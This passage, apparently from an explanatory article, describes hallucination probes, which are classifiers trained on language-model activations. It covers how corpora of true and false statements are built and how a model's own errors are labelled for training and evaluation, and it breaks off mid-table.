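# Hallucination probes trained on labelled true and false statements

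## What is a hallucination probe?

Researchers say a large language model hallucinates when it writes statements that are false or that a source text in the prompt does not support. A hallucination probe is a small classifier that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be false, using the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Its builders train it on examples already labelled true or false and leave the language model unchanged.

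This might work because language models are trained to predict what text comes next. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that good prediction requires "some internal notion" of whether the sentence just finished was true. For example, a likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is a remark that people once believed this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by something about the other planets. If the model predicts different continuations, its internal state must already differ when the first sentence ends, and a classifier might detect that difference.

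Azaria and Mitchell give three reasons why a model might still write a false sentence. First, it generates one token at a time without revising earlier ones, so a plausible start can leave it with no easy way to finish the sentence truthfully. For example, GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is among the largest dwarf planets. Second, there may be many ways to state the truth and only a few ways to get it wrong, so a single false wording can be more likely than any single true one. Third, most systems pick tokens partly at random.

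The argument is strongest for facts that the training text discusses often. It is much weaker for the population of Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town in another of their examples. If the figure appeared nowhere in training, the model has nothing to compare its guess with, so a probe that flags the guess must be detecting something other than its falsity, perhaps a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Researchers still disagree about whether probes detect truth at all.

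### Activations, layers and token positions

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to every vector twice (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). An attention block adds information gathered from the vector's own position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further computation on that position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those probabilities.

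A model's activations are vectors, one per token per layer. OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, the two models in Azaria and Mitchell's experiments, both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers. A typical probe uses only one of these vectors.

What a probe can detect depends on which token and which layer its vector comes from. These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so in "The city of Lima is in Chile" the vector at "Lima" cannot reflect the later word "Chile", while the vector at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that layers near the input handle low-level features and that the last layer mostly serves to predict the next token, so they tried five layers between the middle and the end.

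### The probe itself

Probing is older than current language models. Ferrando and colleagues trace it to papers from 2015 and 2016 that investigated what information a network's inner layers hold. To probe for sentiment, for example, a researcher runs positive and negative sentences through the model, saves the vector from one chosen layer and position for each, trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and tests it on sentences kept out of training. The model stays frozen, meaning that training adjusts only the classifier's weights. A hallucination probe is made the same way, with "true" and "false" as the labels.

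The simplest version is a linear probe. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, write it as

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers. The case for the plainer tool, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) puts it, is that a linear probe can recover only what the activations already encode linearly, whereas a multilayer probe may work out the answer for itself. Even a very accurate linear probe has a limit that Ferrando and colleagues stress: accuracy establishes a correlation between activations and labels, and leaves open whether the model makes any use of the information.

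Probes also differ in when they run. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detection before the model has generated an answer from detection after it has processed one. The earlier probe has to predict an error, because there is no answer yet to judge. Obeso and colleagues run their probe during generation and score every token as the model produces it.

### From "The city of Lima is in Chile" to a score

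The sentence follows a template, "The city of [city] is in [country]", from one of the datasets that Marks and Tegmark (2023) built for *The Geometry of Truth*. To score the sentence, a researcher feeds it to the model and saves one vector. The model doesn't need to generate a reply. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark visualised the vector at layer 15 over the closing full stop.

Marks and Tegmark chose that spot because of an experiment. They gave the model some labelled statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then reran it, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from a run that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The model's verdict moved towards "true" when the replaced activation was at the city's name, at the statement's last word or full stop, or at the very end of the prompt, where the verdict forms. They took the activations at the last word and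 full stop to store a representation of whether the whole statement is true.

The probe then computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and adds a constant. A real vector has thousands of entries, but this example uses three invented ones. Suppose the saved vector is (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), and training has produced weights of (1.5, −0.5, −0.4) and a constant of −0.6. The sum is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.0, which the logistic function turns into a score of 0.73. If "The city of Lima is in Peru" gives the vector (0.1, 0.9, 0.6), its sum is −1.14 and its score is 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the statement about Chile but not the one about Peru.

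A high score here indicates that a statement is false, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's classifier outputs the probability that a statement is true. A score of 0.73 does not guarantee that 73 of every 100 statements with that score are false. Establishing that would require a separate calibration check.

### Four kinds of falsehood

The Lima sentence is false, but the model didn't make the mistake, because a researcher wrote the sentence and the model only received it as input. Azaria and Mitchell's True-False dataset consists of sentences like this. If a probe sorts them well, that shows it can separate true from false input, but not that it can detect errors the model makes.

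A falsehood that the model writes out of ignorance is a different case. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and, under identical instructions, sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They call wrong answers confabulations when they are also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. They distinguish these from misconceptions that a model has absorbed from its training data and repeats every time.

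The term hallucination can also cover statements that the source text in the prompt does not support, whether or not they are true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a prompt stating that Google was founded in 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it is also a hallucination because it contradicts the source, and a probe that perfectly tracked truth about the world would not flag it. The usual terms are *factuality* for agreement with the world and *faithfulness* for agreement with the source, and some researchers would reserve the word hallucination for failures of faithfulness, according to the survey of definitions in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Azaria and Mitchell describe their work as detecting false statements rather than hallucination in that narrower sense.

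*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that goes against what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it. For a language model, "belief" means roughly the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. A model can therefore be wrong without being dishonest. Lying requires that the right answer be available inside the model, and a confabulating model lacks that answer, so there is no reason to assume that one probe will catch both. Marks and Tegmark also set aside compliance, as when a model answers "Paris is in Egypt" because the user asked for an incorrect answer. The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper refers to lying, but their test sentences were either prepared as examples or written by a model that had no incentive to deceive.

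### AUROC, and recall at a fixed false positive rate

A probe gives each item a score, and how many errors it catches depends on where the user sets the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without a set threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

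Suppose a probe gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one makes six pairs. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

To act on the scores, a user still has to pick a threshold. At 0.35, the probe catches both hallucinations, a recall of 100%, but also flags one of the three correct answers, a false positive rate of 33%. At 0.7, it flags no correct answers but catches only one hallucination, a recall of 50%. Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures the share of hallucinations the probe catches while keeping false alarms within a limit the user accepts. If that limit is 10%, the probe can't flag any of the three correct answers, so its recall is 50%.

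The same probe can look quite different on the two measures. On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but at a 10% false positive rate it found only 65% of the hallucinated names, dates and other entities.

### The rival detectors

The alternative that needs the least extra computation uses the probabilities the model already computes. A low probability for the chosen token suggests uncertainty, as does high entropy, where the probability is spread over many candidate tokens. But these figures also depend on phrasing and length. In Azaria and Mitchell's tests, OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the first is a stock phrase. Their classifier gave the first statement a 0.03 chance of being true and the second 0.62.

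Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures a model's uncertainty over the meaning of its answers. The model answers the same question several times, ten in their main experiments. The method then groups answers that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and computes the entropy over the groups. Answers spread across many meanings suggest a confabulation. The method does not detect an error that the model repeats in all ten answers.

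One can also ask the model whether a statement is true, or measure the probability that it replies "True". When Azaria and Mitchell prompted OPT-6.7b this way, its accuracy never exceeded 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence about better models, because in the same paper GPT-4 correctly judged 84% of the sentences that OPT-6.7b had written.

Web checking is the only one of these alternatives that uses outside evidence. Systems such as SAFE and FActScore split a text into separate claims, retrieve sources and judge each claim against them. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence may contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls, so the method can't check text while a model is still writing it.

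Probes are appealing mostly because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations when it generates text. On a model with 7 billion parameters and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe adds about 4,096 multiplications per token, while the forward pass (one run of the text through the model) needs billions. *Grounding Probes* reports a running time below half a millisecond for the probe itself. This makes it feasible to score every token and stop an answer midway.

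A probe takes little extra compute, but only for someone with access to the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues could not run their probe-like baseline on GPT-4 because outside users had no access to its internal states at the time. An outsider can instead run the finished text through a second, open model and probe that one, but this requires another forward pass. The labels also cost money. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to check their training text, and they call this annotation method expensive.

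## How are corpora of true and false statements written?

Labelling statements by hand to train a probe is slow. Researchers can avoid most of that work by writing statements with a procedure that determines in advance whether each one is true or false. Azaria and Mitchell did this because no existing dataset suited them. They needed clearly true or false sentences about facts likely to be in the model's training text, and they needed the sentences sorted into separate topics so that they could train a classifier on some topics and test it on another. FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset, pairs each claim with a passage that may or may not support it, and is not sorted by topic.

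### Swapping values in a table

Five of the six topics in the True-False dataset come from tables. In the table of chemical elements, the row for hydrogen holds its name, atomic number (1), symbol (H), standard state (gas), group (nonmetal) and a distinctive property (the most abundant element in the universe). A template combines the name with one of the values to make a true statement, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false statement, a program picks another row at random and uses its value instead, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two rows share a value, as hydrogen and helium do for standard state, the program picks again.

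The other tables list cities, inventors, animals and the top 200 companies in the Forbes Global 2000. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT, rather than using a table, for "scientific facts that are well known to humans" and then for the opposite of each one. For example, "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" became "The sky is often clear when it's going to rain". Two people checked the results, and the researchers removed 48 facts that at least one checker questioned. The final dataset has 6,084 sentences: 1,458 on cities, 1,200 on companies, 1,008 on animals, 930 on chemical elements, 876 on inventions and 612 on scientific facts.

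Table swapping needs very little human labour, so it scales well. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, applied it to Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts from Wikidata, and produced up to a million labelled statements covering 37 relations, from birthplaces to political parties. For example, the false version of "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" ends in "United States Marine Corps". They wanted a large, difficult set because probes on several public safety datasets scored almost perfectly after only 32 labelled examples, leaving no room to measure the effect of adding more.

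Random swaps often produce absurd statements. The True-False dataset contains "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" and describes a whale with a long snout that digs for termites. A probe could separate such sentences from true ones by detecting that they are odd. A swap can also produce a true statement by accident, because the program compares the new value only with the one in the current row. For example, if "Venezuela" replaced "Spain" in the row for Valencia, the sentence would get the label "false", although Venezuela also has a Valencia.

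### Simple facts in fixed templates

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model represents truth the same way across different subjects and sentence forms. Gaps in the model's knowledge would have made the answer less clear, so they used only statements that their models almost certainly handle correctly. They built several small sets, each with its own fixed template, and combined them for variety.

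The city set covers cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries, excluding city-states and any city that shares its name with another on the list. Each city appears in one true and one false statement. The false countries were drawn in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. China has many large cities, so if every country had been equally likely to be drawn for a false statement, most sentences ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word. Azaria and Mitchell's random choice of rows has much the same effect, since a country with many rows is drawn often.

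Another set uses the template "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". The false statements use a random English word. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the set by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation. Two further sets compare numbers, one using "larger" and the other "smaller", as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten. Each set has one statement for every ordered pair of different numbers, or 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements.

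Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or", choosing the truth of each half independently so that half of the joined statements would be true. If each half of an "and" statement were true with probability 1/2, the whole would be true only a quarter of the time. They therefore made each half true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, because 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2. In the "or" statements, each half is true with probability 1 − 1/√2, about 0.29, so both halves are false half the time.

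These probabilities balance the labels, but a probe could still reach 79% accuracy on the "and" statements by detecting only whether the second half is true. It would be right whenever both halves are true (50% of cases) and whenever the second half is false (29%). A score near 79% on these statements is therefore weak evidence that a probe tracks the truth of the whole sentence.

The "likely" set contains no factual claims. LLaMA-13B wrote passages of up to 100 tokens, and Marks and Tegmark ended each one with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. One passage, the start of a market report on knitted sweaters, ends with a predictable "for". A probe trained on these 10,000 passages learns to separate probable from improbable text, so it is a comparison for probes trained on true and false statements.

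Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", since nearly everyone who knows the facts agrees on them. Their rule against controversial statements is also hard to follow. One of their examples of a true statement is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", but Russia annexed the city in 2014. They also tested on more varied datasets from earlier work, where the labels are less reliable. One of these, CommonClaim, consists of statements that GPT-3 wrote and people judged. It labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, although the answer depends on whether "vegetable" is meant in the botanical or the culinary sense.

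### Why add negations?

Paris and France often occur together in text, and Paris and Japan do so less often. Marks and Tegmark call this feature "close association", and in a set of plain city statements it goes with truth almost perfectly. Negations break the link. Two table rows, Paris–France and Tokyo–Japan, are enough to show how:

| City and country | Often occur together? | "The city of … is in …" | "The city of … is not in …" |
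|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | yes | true | false |
| Tokyo, Japan | yes | true | false |
| Paris, Japan | no | false | true |
| Tokyo, France | no | false | true |

A rule that calls a statement true if its two names often occur together gets all four plain statements right and all four negated statements wrong. Its accuracy over the eight is 50%, the same as guessing. The correlation between co-occurrence and truth drops from +1 on the plain statements to 0 on the full set.

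The word "not" doesn't predict the label either, because half of the negated statements are true. In all eight cases, the statement is true exactly when the names belong together and there is no "not", or when they don't belong together and there is one. No weighted sum of these two features can express that combination, so a linear probe can classify all eight statements correctly only if the language model has already computed something closer to truth and stored it in its activations.

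Real data show a similar but less regular pattern. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. It was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations, and 0.95 for the Spanish translations and −0.89 for their negations. The correlations for negations are negative because a model still assigns the highest probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false. The positive and negative correlations differ in size, so combining statements with their negations weakens the link between truth and probability but does not necessarily remove it.

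Inserting "not" always changes the sentence in the same way, and statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan" are rare in ordinary writing. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a language model writes more varied negations and the researchers filter them by hand. The opposites of "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" then include "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon" and "Water contains no hydrogen atoms". This gives the probe fewer fixed phrases to rely on, but it brings back the need for checking. Some of these opposites are false statements without a negation, so they don't reverse the association between words and truth as inserting "not" does.

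Adding negated statements does not remove familiarity as a possible confounder, because every name in the set probably appeared in the model's training data. The sets used in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) add a third label, "Neither", for statements about invented entities. The other statements concern real cities, drugs and words, and each pairing appears in both a plain and a negated form. Researchers can then test whether a probe classifies statements as false because the names in them are unfamiliar.

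### Choosing plausible falsehoods

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, argue that the random falsehoods in the True-False dataset are unlike the errors a language model would make, and that some of its true statements are so obscure that the model may not have learned them. They also object that the number of possible values varies by property, since an element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in any of many countries.

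They kept the tables and templates but changed how the false value is chosen, using a measure called perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text. For each true statement, their program fills the template with every alternative value in the dataset, and the language model under study computes the perplexity of each resulting sentence. The program then makes its selection in three steps:

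1. It keeps the fact only if the true statement is among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity. Servedio and colleagues take this as a sign that the model knows the fact.
2. It discards every false candidate whose perplexity is 10% or more above that of the true statement. If the true statement has a perplexity of 20, a false one has to come in below 22.
3. It draws one of the remaining candidates at random, with a preference for low perplexity.

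The last step only mildly favours more probable sentences. The program rescales perplexity to run from 0 to 1 over all candidates and weights each sentence by e^(−rescaled perplexity), so the weights lie between about 0.37 and 1. Among candidates that survive the 10% limit, the weights are usually much closer together. A further cut removes the least probable of these candidates, but in practice the 10% limit accounts for most of the selection.

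The resulting falsehoods are much less odd, and they often have lower perplexity than the true statements. The selection also discards most of the data. Of the 5,472 sentences in the original dataset's five table-based topics, 1,570 remain for Llama 2-7b and 1,602 for OPT-6.7b. For animals, 1,008 sentences fall to 116 and 114, respectively. Each model needs its own corpus, because a sentence that is likely under one model may be unlikely under another. This makes it harder to compare probes across models on identical statements.

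Perplexity is also a doubtful test of knowledge. Servedio and colleagues cite evidence that language models often assign similar perplexity to sentences that were in their training data and sentences that weren't. In addition, the filter can accept pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the false version than to the true one, even though the model may have learned the fact incorrectly.

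A more direct check is to test the model on each statement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) starts from 1,208 usable records in a corpus of known facts and replaces each correct value with another from the same relation, so that the false answer is at least of the right type. It keeps a pair only if the model's answer leans towards "true" on the true statement and towards "false" on the false one. This is good evidence that the model can distinguish the two. But the filter also removes facts the model has not learned or gets wrong, which are the cases where a hallucination detector would be most useful.

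### False answers written by a language model

Templates produce short, uniform sentences, but a language model can write false answers to almost any question. For *HaluEval*, the best-known corpus made this way, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and gave ChatGPT each question with its right answer and a background passage. They asked for a plausible wrong answer and described one way to produce it: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, or giving an answer the passage does not support. For a question whose right answer was "U.S. Highway 60", the sample wrong answer was "U.S. Highway 70".

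ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question, one from a single prompt containing all the instructions and one after receiving them in parts over a conversation. A second prompt showed it both answers and asked it to pick the correct one, or the better one if both were wrong. Since both were supposed to be wrong, ChatGPT was in effect picking the more convincing one. Li and colleagues used the same method for 10,000 dialogue replies and 10,000 summaries. The resulting false texts were hard for models to recognise from the text, and ChatGPT itself classified only 62.59% of the question-answering items correctly.

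Labels in such a corpus are less precise than those in a table. An answer at the wrong level of detail may still be true, as "a road in the United States" would be in the highway example. Li and colleagues describe some of the items as factually correct but in conflict with the context. They also note that the quality of the corpus depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions, and that the corpus still needs quality control.

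Length is a more serious problem for training a probe. The prompt allowed wrong answers to have "about 5 more words" than right ones, but the actual gap was larger. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), wrong answers in the question-answering set averaged 66 characters and right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the wrong ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch about 95% of the hallucinations, with a false positive rate of about 10%, without using the answer's content.

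HaluEval isn't unusual in this respect. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that in 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Digits were a much weaker clue, appearing in 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones. Some of the length difference may reflect how models really err, because *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that Mistral's own incorrect answers also tended to be longer. But a probe that learns length from a corpus with an exaggerated gap will still miss short errors and flag long correct answers.

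Word choice can also correlate with the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, built a baseline that uses no activations and scores answers by how much their wording overlaps with the reference answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They conclude that a probe with a similar score may be detecting phrasing. However, the baseline compares each answer with the known right answer, which a real detector doesn't have. Its score of 0.98 therefore does not establish that an answer's wording alone predicts the label, and the length gap is more direct evidence of a shortcut in HaluEval.

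Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to remove such shortcuts at the writing stage. A language model first summarises the style of the correct answers, including their length and tone, and this summary is added to the instructions for writing false ones. A judge model then scores several candidates from 1 to 10, and the highest-scoring one goes into the corpus. On three dialogue datasets, the false replies were closer to the correct ones than replies written by HaluEval's method. The average distance over three measures of textual difference fell from 0.362 to 0.256 on one dataset, but only from 0.418 to 0.398 on another. Matching style reduces the problem but doesn't rule out unmeasured differences.

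Other corpora differ in who writes the falsehood and how much of the text is false. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) pairs reference answers to trivia questions with wrong answers from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. These are real model errors, but the model under study may never make them, and the true and false answers come from different sources. ReFact, a benchmark used in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), consists of answers several sentences long with false facts planted in them. Human annotators reviewed the samples, and the dataset records the position of each planted fact, so a researcher can train a probe to locate an error within an answer.

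A language model can also write both the true and the false statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 11 alternatives to the True-False dataset, ranging from simple comparisons to facts that take several steps of inference, and asked it for 100 true and 100 false statements per category. This is a quick way to vary the logical structure of the training data, but the labels are only as reliable as the model that wrote them.

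### Balance, pairs and splits

Most of these corpora contain about as many false statements as true ones. This balance gives a probe plenty of examples of both classes and makes accuracy easy to interpret, since guessing yields 50%. In ordinary use, false statements may be much rarer. For *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) built test sets of 800 city sentences from the True-False dataset, 10% of them false. A classifier trained on OPT-6.7b's layer 20 activations for a roughly balanced set of other topics found 74% of the false sentences, but only a third of the sentences it flagged were false.

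Pairing true and false statements controls for subject matter. If every question or city appears once with a true ending and once with a false one, learning which subjects tend to go with errors doesn't help a probe. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) uses an especially strict version, in which the paired statements differ only in how they continue, such as "Paris" or "Berlin" after "The capital of France is". These pairs barely differ in length, though "Paris" is still the more familiar continuation. Pairing also prevents a probe from using subject matter as a clue, which might help in practice because a model's own errors probably cluster in certain subjects.

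Finally, researchers have to decide which statements to keep for testing. Azaria and Mitchell left out one whole topic at a time, so a probe tested on cities had trained only on inventions, elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. A random split is a much easier test. Aiersilan's synthetic set has 400 items but draws on only 78 entries (30 countries, 20 chemical elements, 20 literary works and 8 planets), so some entries must appear more than twice. The split into training and test data balances the classes but doesn't keep entries apart, so the same capital city may appear in both. The probe's near-perfect score on that set may come partly from memorising particular answers, which a test on an unseen topic would rule out.

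## How are a model's own hallucinations collected and labelled?

Researchers can let the model write freely and check its text afterwards, rather than writing false statements themselves. This collects the model's own hallucinations, but any mistakes in the checking lead to wrong labels.

### Matching short answers to a reference

Trivia is the easiest case, because datasets such as TriviaQA supply a short correct answer to each question. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) trained probes on answers to 20,000 TriviaQA questions. Three small models each answered every question 32 times, with some randomness, and a program marked an answer as correct if its text roughly matched the reference answer. This produced 640,000 answers per model before duplicates were removed, with no human labelling. A model often gets the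 same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, which makes subject matter a less useful clue for the probe.

Another common way to compare an answer with the reference is ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure from summarisation research. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and calculates what share of each text those words make up. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the shared word is the whole reference but a sixth of the answer, so the score is (2 × 1 × 1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 0.29. With a commonly used threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference were the full sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" would share five of its six words, score 0.83 and count as correct.

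A language model acting as a judge can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. *The Illusion of Progress* compared one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, with ROUGE-L on 200 answers from a Mistral model, deliberately including many on which the two methods disagreed. Three people labelled each answer. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. The 40% and 74% figures would probably be higher on a random sample.

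The choice of labels can greatly change a detector's measured performance. On the same set of Mistral answers to real Google queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with the judge's. For a Llama model on TriviaQA, switching to the judge's labels instead raised perplexity's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.79.

Some replies are neither right nor wrong. For example, a model might ask which person with a common name the user means. The matching program used by Bhandari and colleagues marks this as an error because the reply doesn't contain the reference answer. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for such replies, which made up at most 1.35% of any model's TriviaQA answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the share was 4.0% for Gemma-2-2B, 15.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and 21.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. A probe trained on TriviaQA is given few requests for clarification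 labelled "incorrect", so it may score lower on PopQA for not flagging replies that contain no factual error.

Studies also differ in how they label refusals. In *CHORD* (2026), a judge model sorts replies into correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions, and abstentions such as "I don't know" then count as correct. *The Illusion of Progress* uses much the same three groups but counts refusals as hallucinations, so a probe trained on its labels could score well partly by detecting refusals.

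Even a capable judge can mislabel answers if it applies the wrong standard. Suppose the reference answer is "Leonardo da Vinci" and the model adds that he was born in 1452. A judge instructed to flag anything the reference does not support will flag this answer, even though the date is true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 answers from three open models. A person labelled every answer for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the reference was not enough to decide. Under the paper's definition, true extra details are acceptable, but a false one makes the whole answer a hallucination.

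A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two annotators' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between the automatic methods and the human labels was substantially lower. For most combinations of judge and answering model, this agreement improved when the judge was prompted to assess whether an answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it.

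Obeso and colleagues avoid many doubtful cases in their own TriviaQA data. They sample five answers to each question, have a language model grade them, and keep the question only if all five are right or all five are wrong. A single grading mistake usually removes a question instead of mislabelling it. But the filter also removes questions that the model gets right only some of the time, including many of the confabulations that Farquhar and colleagues describe. The remaining answers have more accurate labels but are probably easier to classify than those a user would see.

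### Labelling names and dates in long answers

A biography or a legal summary may contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, and there is no reference answer to match it against. Obeso and colleagues label such text by searching the web. They check entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of whole claims. Systems that check claims usually restate each one first, which makes it hard to tell which tokens the verdict applies to. An entity has a definite place in the text. Their method has five steps:

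1. **Write the prompts.** They started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and added a set about ten times larger, LongFact++. Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, proposed 1,000 narrow topics, such as the way herpesviruses copy their DNA, and a language model wrote 20 questions on each. Another 500 prompts ask for biographies, about 1,000 ask for text with references, and 500 concern landmark US court cases.
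2. **Generate the answers.** The target model answers each prompt once, in up to 2,048 tokens. An added instruction asks for as many specific details as possible. The two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, each wrote 8,000 long answers for training, and three others wrote 2,000 each.
3. **Check the entities.** Claude 4 Sonnet receives the prompt and the answer, copies out each entity, searches the web and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity must be correct in its sentence, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery counts as an error.
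4. **Find them in the text.** A program discards any entity that doesn't match the answer word for word. This removes hallucinations by Claude itself, which in one example flagged the size of an investment by Accel Partners, a firm the answer had never mentioned.
5. **Label the tokens.** Each token takes the label of the entity it belongs to. "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" both count as hallucinated, and tokens outside any entity count as not hallucinated.

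The prompts partly determine which errors the corpus contains. Asking for many details gives a model more chances to invent some. Obeso and colleagues also chose famous court cases because models often refused to discuss lesser-known ones, and a refusal gives little to train on. The share of false entities in such a corpus therefore doesn't reliably indicate the share in ordinary use.

Entities are also an imperfect unit for labelling factual errors. Half of the marked passages in Llama-3.1-8B's LongFact++ answers have five tokens or fewer, and 90% have at most 13. But some errors are in how a claim connects real things. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy exists, and only the claim about the person may be false. Claude tends to mark the whole phrase in such cases, so even "to" and "the" are labelled "hallucinated". In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last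 digits are wrong. The training loss allows for this by rewarding a probe that gives at least one token in the passage a high score.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reuses these entity labels to label whole answers, marking an answer "hallucinated" if at least 10% of its entities are "Not Supported". The median answer from Llama-3.1-8B has 13 marked entities, so a typical answer needs at least two such entities to be labelled hallucinated. Length is a much weaker clue to an answer's label here than in HaluEval. The median length in the test set is 759 tokens for hallucinated answers and 688 for the others, and for Llama-3.3-70B the two figures are almost equal.

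### How accurate are the web-search labels?

Labels of this kind are used to both train and test probes. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, runs a probe on answers to LongFact++ prompts and uses a language model's judgements of the entities as the ground truth. Mistakes in the labels can therefore impair a probe's training and distort its test score.

Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 of Claude's entities by web search without seeing its labels, and the person agreed with Claude on 42 of them (84%). With so few items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check covered only entities Claude had picked out, so it can't reveal errors Claude overlooked.

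To measure the pipeline's mistakes, the researchers built a test with known errors. A language model rewrote Wikipedia passages in a conversational style and then inserted subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations, while the researchers recorded the position of each. The pipeline found 729 (80.6%) of the 904 errors inserted across 100 samples. It missed the rest because Claude never extracted them for checking; every inserted error that Claude did extract received the right label. The pipeline also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

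Consider what these rates would do to 1,000 entities, assuming that 200 are false and that Claude extracts all the true ones:

| | Labelled "hallucinated" | Labelled "supported" | Never extracted |
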